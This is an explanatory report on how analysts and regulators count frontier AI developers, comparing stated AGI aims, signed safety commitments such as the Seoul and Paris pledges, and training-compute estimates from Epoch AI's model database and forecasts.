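# Counting and tracking frontier AI developers

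## What a frontier AI developer is and what a count is for

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models, the kind that can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, at or near the highest current level of capability or computing effort. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is one on any definition. Beyond the obvious names, the number depends on who counts. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on AI models, chips and companies, estimates the computing capacity of five: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against model makers, first used its new powers in August 2026, when it sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's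 *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

Both numbers can be right because they count different things. Epoch began with the largest developers in the United States, the industry its staff know best, but its definition would also include developers with fewer chips whose models compete globally, such as the leading Chinese laboratories (Epoch AI, 2026). The AI Office wrote to providers of general-purpose AI models, a legal category that includes models well below the frontier. Providers of the most capable class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", received additional questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

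Not every provider got a letter, so neither figure is a complete count. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions about copyright went to some 30 developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. A company that had published its summary and answered enquiries on time might not be among them.

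Counts of frontier AI developers agree more about the core of the group than about the organisations just behind it. The European Commission has described systemic-risk models as the work of "a handful of companies", and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* uses the same phrase for the makers of the most powerful systems.

### How a frontier model is made

A developer needs chips, data, staff and money. The staff write the training software and gather an enormous collection of text, code and images. In pretraining, the chips run a program that repeatedly predicts pieces of that collection and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to make the next predictions slightly better. Post-training then uses examples and trial and error to turn the predictor into an assistant that can follow instructions or work through a hard problem. After release, the developer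 needs chips again to run the model for customers, which the industry calls inference.

Compute is the capacity of specialised chips to carry out the calculations that all of this requires. Two units for it recur in the literature. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP that went into training it. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, Epoch AI puts the total at about 2 × 10^25. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a quantity of chips, expressed as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated speed:

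H100e = number of chips × (rated speed of the chip ÷ rated speed of an H100)

H100e measures how fast a developer's chips could complete its next training run, rather than how many operations (FLOP) a finished run used. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100's rated speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At that speed, one H100 would need about 160 years to perform 10^25 operations, and 10,000 would need about six days. Real training runs take longer because chips do not sustain their rated speed.

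Each input leaves traces that an outsider can count. Chips need buildings and electricity. OpenAI's fleet had a power capacity of about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI compares to the average use of 1.5 million American homes. Developers recruit staff through job advertisements, and researchers publish papers. Money appears in funding rounds, company accounts and press reports. Data is the hardest of the four to trace, and many developers have given the EU only sketchy summaries of their data, or none.

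There is less public data on AI companies' compute spending than on their revenue, funding or staff. Epoch AI's company database covers 11 firms and holds 74 revenue reports, 60 funding rounds and 51 staff counts, but only 14 records of compute spending. Yet compute makes up the majority of AI companies' expenses, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Caputo (2025) argues that because large-scale pretraining uses scarce resources, regulators can track these inputs to see which companies are scaling up and roughly predict what their next models will be able to do. But Caputo also sees evidence that ever-larger pretraining is ending, which would weaken any rule that relies on it.

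The last trace is the model itself. Some developers keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access, while others release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. A list limited to the five largest American developers can therefore leave out organisations that are only months behind them. Having a capable model also doesn't show that a firm can make one, because it can download a near-frontier open-weight model and sell services built on it without ever having trained anything large.

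### The unit of count

Before counting developers, one has to decide what makes one developer rather than two. There are four candidates in use.

Regulators use the legal entity as their unit because a fine has to be imposed on someone. Under the AI Act, a "provider" is a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* reproduces the wording. Anthropic is an easy case because it is an independent company that sells its own models. A firm that commissions a model and markets it under its own brand also qualifies, even if it has never trained a model itself.

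Epoch AI treats Google DeepMind as the developer, rather than its parent company Google or Google's parent, Alphabet. Google rents out much of its computing capacity, some of it to Anthropic, and uses more for search, advertising and other business, so the group's total is a poor guide to what the laboratory can train. But the laboratory is hard to separate from the company, and Epoch does not know how much of DeepMind's compute and research supports Google's core business. The choice of unit can change the number of developers as well as their size. Until 2023 Alphabet had two such laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, so a count by laboratory would include two developers and a count by group only one.

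Counting corporate groups shows who controls AI developers. xAI, the maker of the Grok models, is now part of the rocket company SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI. A count by group treats SpaceX as one developer and assigns it all of its data centres, including capacity that it rents to Anthropic and Google. This reflects ownership correctly but is misleading about which company trains which models.

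Most public databases count models. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models with training compute of at least 10^25 FLOP. They came from only 12 developers, including OpenAI with eight models, Google with six, Anthropic with five and the Saudi oil company Aramco with one. The total also depends on how variants are counted, and Epoch does not count adapted versions of a model separately. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats V3 and R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as one model because R1 is V3 with further post-training.

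Several writers argue against using the model as the unit of regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the frontier moves too quickly for a definition based on models to last, and that the corporate entity is a more stable concept. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want statutes to cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. However, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cautions that thresholds based on a developer's size may miss firms like DeepSeek. The organisation is still the better unit for a count of developers, and its models are evidence that it belongs on the list.

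### Threshold rules and rank rules

A count can use a threshold rule, which includes everyone above a fixed level, or a rank rule, which includes those closest to the current leader. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses both. It defines a model as "large-scale" if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and as "frontier" if it was in the top ten by training compute when it came out.

A fixed level of training compute falls further behind the frontier each year. If the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, as it has recently, a run that matches today's largest will be about a fifth the size of the leader's after one year and about a hundredth after three. Meanwhile, chips improve and budgets grow, so more organisations can afford runs that only the leader could afford before. By Epoch AI's count, only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2020, but developers released more than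 40 at that scale in 2023. By May 2025 there were at least 324.

The number of models above higher compute thresholds is also growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from roughly 30 when it was written. Under a relative rule, which counts only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 models a year throughout. These are forecasts of models, fitted to data that end in 2023. The number of developers should rise more slowly because the big ones release several models each, but the upward direction is hard to dispute. Epoch's separate forecast for models above 10^26 FLOP ranges from 61 by 2030 in its conservative scenario to 528 in its aggressive one, up from one in February 2025.

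One weakness of rank rules is that someone has to pick the cut-off. An earlier version of Epoch AI's "frontier" definition used the top five models instead of the top ten. A top-ten rule also cannot show how many leading models there are, since the count is always ten. A rule based on distance from the leader is more informative because the count rises when rivals catch up and falls when the leader pulls away.

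The EU's threshold mixes the two ideas. The European Commission says the 10^25 figure is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far. That aim is relative but the figure is fixed, so it becomes a worse proxy every year unless the Commission raises it, which it has the power to do. The British government's definition, which *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) adopts, uses no number and covers models that can "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This definition does not go out of date, but applying it requires testing the models.

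### Three uses of a count

The most common reason to count developers is to know whom to monitor. Three US states have enacted laws that require safety frameworks from frontier developers, and Congress is considering measures too, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). For monitoring, the worst error is to miss a developer, because nobody then examines its training runs and safety practices. Including an irrelevant developer wastes a letter and some staff time. But there is a limit to how inclusive the list can be. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute-based oversight as a light burden because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Kumar and Manning warn that governments that underestimate how many models their thresholds will cover may fail to build the capacity to enforce their own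 rules.

A second use is to know how many parties an agreement needs, such as one to slow down or to share safety tests. The number of pairs that must trust one another rises from 10 with five parties to 435 with thirty. Including an irrelevant party is usually the more serious risk, because it makes the agreement look harder to reach and may give that party a veto over an agreement that would have worked without it. Leaving out a true rival of the leaders would do more harm, but such a rival is the hardest to overlook and can join later. The count also depends on whether the parties are developers or states. Epoch's five developers count as one state, the United States, and adding the leading Chinese laboratories makes two.

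Counts are also used to measure concentration, meaning how much of frontier development a few organisations control. Leaving out a developer with 1% of the total hardly changes the result, but an error in the total changes every developer's share. OpenAI accounts for about 28% of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to its five developers at the end of 2025, but only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Counting the owners of compute instead of its users produces a different group. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute in the same quarter. Only Google and Meta are in both groups of five. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

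### Five tests for a method

No method of counting suits all three uses, so it helps to put the same five tests to each.

A measure is valid if it correlates with being at the frontier, as training compute roughly does. But Epoch's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes a model from Aramco and none from DeepSeek, and few people who follow the field would rank Aramco above DeepSeek.

Coverage, the share of existing developers that a method finds, tends to be high among leading developers and low among the rest. Of the 324 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as of May 2025, only 156 met the criteria for Epoch AI's database of notable models, and the database cannot include models that their developers never reveal.

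Lag is the time between a change in what a developer does and its appearance in the measure. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of the data for their forecast because models enter the database some months after their release. Developers also release models some time after training them, so a count of released models describes an earlier state of the frontier.

Counting takes work, both for those who count and for those who must answer their questions. Reading a public leaderboard takes little effort. To find models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI reviewed company releases, benchmark rankings and download figures, and still could not rule out that another 22 models were above the threshold. The AI Office can compel companies to answer, backed by fines of up to 3% of annual turnover, but that requires a statute, trained staff and jurisdiction over the company.

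A count resists manipulation to the extent that developers cannot change the result by choosing what to reveal. They can often change it a good deal, because *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that most information about their practices is disclosed by choice. Rivals can also distort the result. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 relies on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and Epoch AI widens its margin of error for that reason. A developer that wants to stay off a list can withhold its models and papers, but it would find a gigawatt of electricity demand harder to hide.

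## Counting by stated aims and signed commitments

The easiest way to count developers is to rely on what organisations say about themselves. Some say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. Others sign public commitments written for frontier developers. Anyone can collect these declarations online, but each organisation largely decides for itself whether it is counted.

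### The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's surveys

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, has used this method more fully than anyone else. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 projects, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 across 37 countries. Both aimed to list every active project in the world, whereas earlier surveys had picked out notable examples.

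To qualify in 2020, a project had to have worked towards building AGI at some point since the start of 2018. It could describe its own goal as AGI, or do research on something that others would consider AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence (AI that significantly exceeds human intelligence). It also had to show signs of activity in those three years, such as a paper, a blog post or an updated website. An appendix lists projects that talked about AGI but did little else, which are not counted among the 72.

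The rule was stricter for deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which underlies today's frontier models. A group that did only deep learning counted only if it explicitly said it was trying to build AGI. There were too many such groups to examine one by one, and including them all would have shown little except that deep learning was popular. This was reasonable in 2020, but it made the count depend on how groups described their aims in the part of the field where the frontier developers were about to emerge. Google Brain, for instance, is not among the 72 counted.

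According to GCRI, Baum went through 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of AGI conference proceedings and two online lists for the first survey, and ran keyword searches on Google and Google Scholar. The 2020 team extended the coverage of the journal and conferences to newer issues and proceedings. It also searched Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, and GitHub, where programmers publish code, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey.

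The authors then coded seven attributes of each project: the type of institution, whether its code was open, any military connections, its countries, its stated goals, its engagement with safety, and its size. They took stated goals literally. Most companies never said they wanted to make money, so the authors did not count them as seeking profit.

Thirty-nine projects were based at least partly in private corporations, and 15 at least partly in universities. The United States led 32 projects and China five. Nine projects had identifiable military connections, mostly funding for basic research. Most projects were small or medium-sized, and the largest had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest.

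### From 45 projects to 72

The number of active projects hardly grew between 2017 and 2020, even though the count rose from 45 to 72. Using what they had since learned, Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017: the original 45, another 24 that Baum had missed and that were still active in 2020, and one that Baum had missed but that had since stopped. Over the next three years, 13 of the 70 became inactive and 15 new ones started, which gives 72.

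The rest of the increase came from a wider search. The second survey found 39 new projects, 14 of them through Crunchbase, 11 through GitHub and one through a reader. The 2017 methods alone would have found 13 new projects and brought the total to 46.

The comparison also gives a rare measurement of coverage. Baum found 45 of the 70 projects now known for 2017, or about 64%, and the true share is lower if the second search missed some too. The authors therefore call their count of 72 a lower bound. They used only published information and searched mainly in English. Six of the projects active in 2017 had no public presence at the time, perhaps because they were in "stealth mode", and the authors infer that about six more might have been invisible in 2020. That estimate is probably too low, because it is based only on hidden projects that later became public.

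The figure of 72 is generous in two other respects. A project that publicly disbanded in 2019 still counts as active in 2020, because the count uses a three-year window. Each project also counts separately, so OpenCog and SingularityNET are two entries although Ben Goertzel led both, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also has two.

Few of the 72 became frontier developers. Of the five whose computing capacity Epoch AI estimates, OpenAI and DeepMind are on the 2020 list under their own names, and Meta appears through CommAI, a project of Facebook AI Research. The other two, Anthropic and xAI, did not exist yet. Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, which have since trained large general-purpose models, also had research groups on the list. Including these three brings the total to six of the 72, or 8%. Most of the others were small companies, university programmes that model how a mind is organised,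 and enthusiasts with a page on GitHub.

Used as a list of developers to monitor, the survey would have consisted mostly of false positives, though that was not its purpose. Filtering by project size, which the survey recorded, would have shortened the list considerably. The four largest projects in 2020 were OpenAI and DeepMind, which became frontier developers, and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, which did not. Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that size is an imperfect and possibly misleading proxy for capacity, and four projects is a tiny sample, but a stated aim was a much better predictor when the project also had a large staff.

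### Who names the goal now

The investor Aaron Rosenberg recalled in The Guardian's *‘It’s missing something’* (2025) that in 2020 it was "almost blasphemous" to say that AGI was on the horizon. Today the biggest developers commonly say so. Elon Musk has described the overarching goal of xAI as building "a good AGI", according to a table on the website Keep the Future Human, which campaigns against building AGI. The table also quotes DeepSeek on "shared AGI goals" and reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects stronger models and more computing power to bring the company closer to AGI. For another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, the table relies on a newspaper report that the company saw video generation as a pathway to AGI, which is weaker evidence than a company's own words.

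OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in early 2025 that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", so a search for the usual keywords could miss one of the leading developers. GCRI's rule would still include Anthropic, because it has said plainly enough that it is trying to build something most people would call AGI.

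Some large firms have named divisions after the goal of superintelligence. Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and Microsoft announced its own superintelligence team that November. Other organisations exist only for this purpose. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, announced that it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes two newer laboratories that want AI to improve itself. Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars, and Discovery Loop plans to use its automated research system on its own AI designs first.

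More recent lists use different inclusion rules. *AGI Research*, a brief by Javaheri (2024) for the investment data firm PitchBook, defined the field as work on software that can reason, solve problems and adapt to new challenges without task-specific programming. This definition depends on the software's intended abilities, regardless of what the organisation calls it, and almost any developer of general-purpose models would now meet it. The table on Keep the Future Human is closer to GCRI's approach because it supports each entry with a quotation, but it covers prominent companies and does not replace a worldwide search.

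Repeating the GCRI survey today under the 2020 rule would probably give a much larger count. Part of the increase would be real, but part would come from deep-learning companies that have trained general models for years and only recently begun to call their goal AGI.

### Signatures as declarations

Companies also declare themselves by signing safety commitments. A company that signs a text addressed to frontier developers accepts, at least publicly, that it is one or hopes to be one. Signing is a bigger step than writing a sentence in a blog post because the company also makes promises, though most of these are voluntary. Duties to notify or register are separate because a company cannot decline them.

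The table shows how many companies signed each of five commitments and how many of Epoch AI's five developers were among them.

| Commitment | Companies | Of Epoch AI's five | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | 16, later 20 | 5 | DeepSeek, Alibaba |
| Frontier Model Forum (members in June 2025) | 6 | 4 | xAI, Mistral AI, all Chinese developers |
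| EU Code of Practice (September 2026) | 21, plus xAI for one chapter | 3 in full, 1 in part | Meta, the large Chinese developers |
| White House commitment (September 2026) | 6 | 5 | Microsoft, Amazon, all Chinese developers |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | 9 or 10 | 2 | Google, Meta, xAI, all Chinese developers |

The Seoul commitments had the widest geographical reach. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit in South Korea in May 2024, including Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Their commitments included not developing or deploying a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. By February 2025 the British government had added more names to its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). DeepSeek was not among them, although it had just released R1, the model that made it famous worldwide.

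The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, has a stricter test. According to its *Membership*, a member must document its safety practices, commit to at least three years of financial support, and show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The six members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Frontier Model Forum is unusual in having a capability rule that an outsider could apply. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as one that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The rule is fairly lenient, since a developer can trail the leader by almost a year and still qualify. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so their makers, including leading Chinese laboratories, should pass comfortably. Yet no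 Chinese company was a member. Far fewer companies are members than meet the Forum's definition, so a count of members measures willingness to join and pay as much as capability.

The EU Code of Practice has the opposite problem. It is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing reduces a provider's administrative burden, so small firms have good reason to sign. As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but also the Italian telecoms company Fastweb and little-known firms such as Dweve and Open Hippo.

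Signatories of the safety chapter are not necessarily frontier developers. The chapter's obligations concern only the most advanced models, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* allows a provider to sign it even if the provider has no such model and does not intend to develop one.

xAI signed only the safety chapter and accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", as TechInformed reported. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews (2025). Neither decision tells us anything about how advanced the two companies' models are.

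The number of signatories has also fallen, though this does not show that the industry is shrinking. Euronews reported 26 initial signatories in August 2025. In April 2026 the European Commission still listed small firms such as Accexible, which was no longer on the list by September.

On 29 September 2026 six American companies signed a commitment at the White House: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signing followed a roundtable with President Trump, so the list is partly a record of which American companies attended. It also matches Epoch AI's five developers plus their main chip supplier, which makes it look like the most accurate list of all. The signatures may come to mean more, because the White House task force expects the companies to set up safety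 teams and arrange outside evaluation by the end of December, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. It is not known what happens to a company that misses the deadline.

Even the signatories of a single document can be hard to count. The Paris Call, a declaration of 9 November 2026, commits developers to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down their models. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups, and notes that the text remains open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese laboratory Sakana AI.

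Neither version includes Google, Meta, or the governments of the United States and China. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also notes their absence. Both versions include Black Forest Labs, which is best known for image generators, and Synthesia, which makes video avatars and corporate training videos. A count of frontier developers based on the Paris Call would therefore include Synthesia but leave out Google DeepMind.

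Google has no general objection to signing. LaCasse lists it with Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development that followed a meeting with King Charles III. A company may decline to sign a particular text because of its wording, host or legal effect. A signature is therefore modest evidence that a company is near the frontier, but its absence is almost no evidence against that.

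### Money, silence and changing words

Stated aims can be misleading, most obviously because claiming to pursue AGI can attract money. Fortune reported that predictions of AGI help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and that many researchers regard these predictions as marketing. Small projects have a similar incentive. Fitzgerald and colleagues found many projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it, so they put them in a separate category.

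Money can distort the count, but investors who believe an ambitious claim also provide the means to pursue it. Discovery Loop, for example, has backing and computing power from Google, Axios reported. Some organisations that would be false positives when they are announced stop being so once the funding arrives.

Counting by stated aims can also undercount, because some developers don't disclose theirs. A start-up may hide its plans from competitors, and a company that expects new regulation has a reason to describe its work modestly. Governments can hide more than either. The 2020 survey found no public sign of a military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but acknowledged that such a programme might well be classified. This limitation matters most for monitoring and treaties, where the main concern is undeclared projects, because a list of declarations can't show whether any exist.

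The words in stated aims also change meaning, which makes counts from different years hard to compare. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in March 2026 that AGI had already been achieved. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that there is no universally accepted definition with which to contradict him. If Huang is right, saying that a company is aiming at AGI no longer means much. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), OpenAI has moved away from thinking of AGI as a single event, and an aim with no clear finishing point is harder to code.

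The term "superintelligence" is also becoming less precise. President Trump published the September commitment as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the term there refers to AI in general. A researcher who coded the six signers by the accord's title would record them all as pursuing superintelligence, even though the text does not use the term in that sense.

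### Finding projects before they have chips

Still, declarations can reveal a project earlier than any measure of what it has built. The three largest projects in Baum's 2017 GCRI survey were DeepMind, the Human Brain Project and OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. A threshold on training compute would have been little use at the time because so few large models existed. But anyone who followed the survey's three largest entries would have been watching two of today's five leading developers five years before ChatGPT was released.

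The work also takes few resources. Three authors and four research assistants gathered most of the data for the 2020 survey in about four months, without legal powers or access to confidential figures. Most of the false positives would be quick to recheck a year later, since a project with five staff and no money is easy to rule out. The entries that deserve attention combine a declared aim with new funding, well-known researchers or a supply of computing power.

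Recursive Superintelligence and Discovery Loop both meet that description. Safe Superintelligence met it from the start, when it had a famous founder, a stated goal and no product. A count of released models could not have included it then.

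## Counting by the models developers release

Most published counts of frontier AI developers start from released models. These are firmer evidence than stated aims, because anyone can announce a plan to build AGI, but few organisations can afford to train a large general-purpose model. The method is to collect released models, estimate each one's training compute, drop those below a cut-off, and group the rest by developer. The cut-off can instead be a capability score, which produces a different list.

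### Collecting the models

Most counts draw on Epoch AI's database, which in late November 2026 had records of 3,731 models and training-compute figures for 1,429 (38%) of them. Epoch AI marked 521 models as certainly or possibly trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. It finds new models through a weekly automated web search and its staff's reading, and expects to add major ones within two weeks of release. Forecasters mostly use the smaller set of 1,128 "notable" models. A model is notable if it advanced the state of the art, has more than 1,000 citations or a million monthly users, cost over $1 million to train, or has historical significance.

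For its mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI started with seven companies known to have enough chips: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and the Chinese firm ByteDance. Its staff also searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest models known to exceed that threshold, and checked two leaderboards that focus on China. The leaderboard search can find developers nobody had thought of, but only if someone has tested their models.

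### Estimating training compute

When a developer reports the size of its model and of its training data, the estimate is a simple multiplication. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the usual rule for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To make a prediction, the model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

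Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and less than half the 10^26 FLOP threshold in a former US executive order.

In models with a "mixture of experts" design, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the rule needs adjusting to count only those active parameters. DeepSeek builds its models this way, which helps explain why none of them were on the mid-2025 list despite being so capable.

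The other route to an estimate is through the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × rated speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that the chips sustain. Epoch AI calculated the compute for an older Meta model, Llama 2 70B, both ways. Meta reported about 1.72 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, each rated at about 312 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation, that comes to 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The model's 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens give 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, only 9% more.

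Epoch AI prefers the first method when both are possible, because the second usually requires guessing utilisation. It estimates that utilisation is typically 30% to 50% for large training runs. For reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, Epoch AI has assumed only 5% to 20%, because the model spends much of that time generating answers, which uses the chips less fully. Hardware-based estimates will become less certain as developers spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning.

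When a developer discloses neither a model's size nor its training hardware, Epoch AI estimates the training compute from the model's scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

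An error of that size can change how many developers are counted. Alibaba trained Qwen-2.5 72B with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, but the benchmark method estimated 1.5 × 10^25. If Alibaba had disclosed nothing, this estimate alone would have added the company to the count.

Benchmark estimates do not work for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so score higher for reasons other than training compute. Epoch's mid-2025 list includes OpenAI's o1 and o3 without a compute figure because OpenAI probably built them on a model already above the threshold. Eight of the list's 33 entries, all from OpenAI or Google, have no figure.

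The estimates are weakest for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which account for 19 of the 33 models on Epoch's list. Nine of the 33 have what Epoch calls high-precision estimates, and none of the nine is from these companies. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the Stanford University institute's annual AI Index, found that all three have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models.

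### Twelve developers, or five, or two

The 12 developers on the mid-2025 list were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral AI, the American start-up Inflection AI, Nvidia, ByteDance, Zhipu AI, Huawei and Aramco. The table shows how that number changes with the cut-off, based on Epoch AI's published estimates.

| Cut-off (FLOP) | Developers | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
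| 10^25 | 12 | |
| 2 × 10^25 | 8 | Aramco, Huawei, Inflection AI, Nvidia |
| 4.6 × 10^25 (a tenth of the largest run) | 5 | ByteDance, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI |
| 10^26 | 2 | Google, Meta, OpenAI |

Doubling the threshold from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP removes four developers, a third of the total. None of the four has a model estimated above 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so correcting an error of the usual size could remove them even at the original threshold. Estimates can also be too low, and some of Epoch's 22 borderline models may belong above 10^25 FLOP.

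The relative rule, which keeps every developer within a factor of ten of the largest training run, gives the same five developers whose computing capacity Epoch AI estimates. This agreement is encouraging, but the two methods only barely agree. Meta qualifies only through Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training at the time. Gemini 1.0 Ultra is the only Google model with a numerical estimate above the cutoff, at 5.0 × 10^25.

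At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, only Anthropic and xAI remain, and the Anthropic figure is speculative. Some OpenAI and Google models without compute figures may also meet the threshold. A list of frontier developers without OpenAI would be hard to defend, so the usefulness of a high threshold depends on how much the leading developers disclose about their compute.

Disputes over individual models affect a count of developers less than a count of models. For instance, three entries on the list are video generators, and Kumar and Manning note that it is unclear whether the AI Act treats such models as general-purpose. Without them, the list has 30 models but the same 12 developers. Removing a disputed model changes the number of developers only if it is its developer's only entry. Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia have one entry each.

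Grouping models by developer can also introduce errors. Epoch AI records Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind as three organisations, so anyone who counts the names in its organisation column without merging these three will count too many developers. Stanford HAI, which uses the same database, lists DeepMind's work under Google.

The number of models a developer releases is also a poor guide to its standing. By Stanford HAI's count, OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic seven. Meta released three, the same as the University of Illinois. Such rankings mostly reflect how often an organisation releases new models and how many versions it names separately.

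Even the totals change with the date of the count. Stanford HAI's chapter gives 50 American and 30 Chinese notable models for 2025, based on a February 2026 copy of Epoch's database. Stanford HAI's website gives 59 and 35, probably because Epoch keeps adding older models.

### Forecasting the number of models

Two teams have forecast how many models will pass the thresholds. Kumar and Manning start with all the compute available for AI and assume it grows about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with the lower one given three times the weight. They assume that 40% of this compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

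They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They fill each size range with randomly drawn models until the compute runs out, and run the simulation 1,000 times.

The median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306. Above 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81, with a 90% range of 45 to 148. For the relative threshold, the median is 14 to 16 new models a year, and the 90% ranges run from 6 to 35. Narrowing that threshold from a factor of ten to about three roughly halves the median, to between six and eight.

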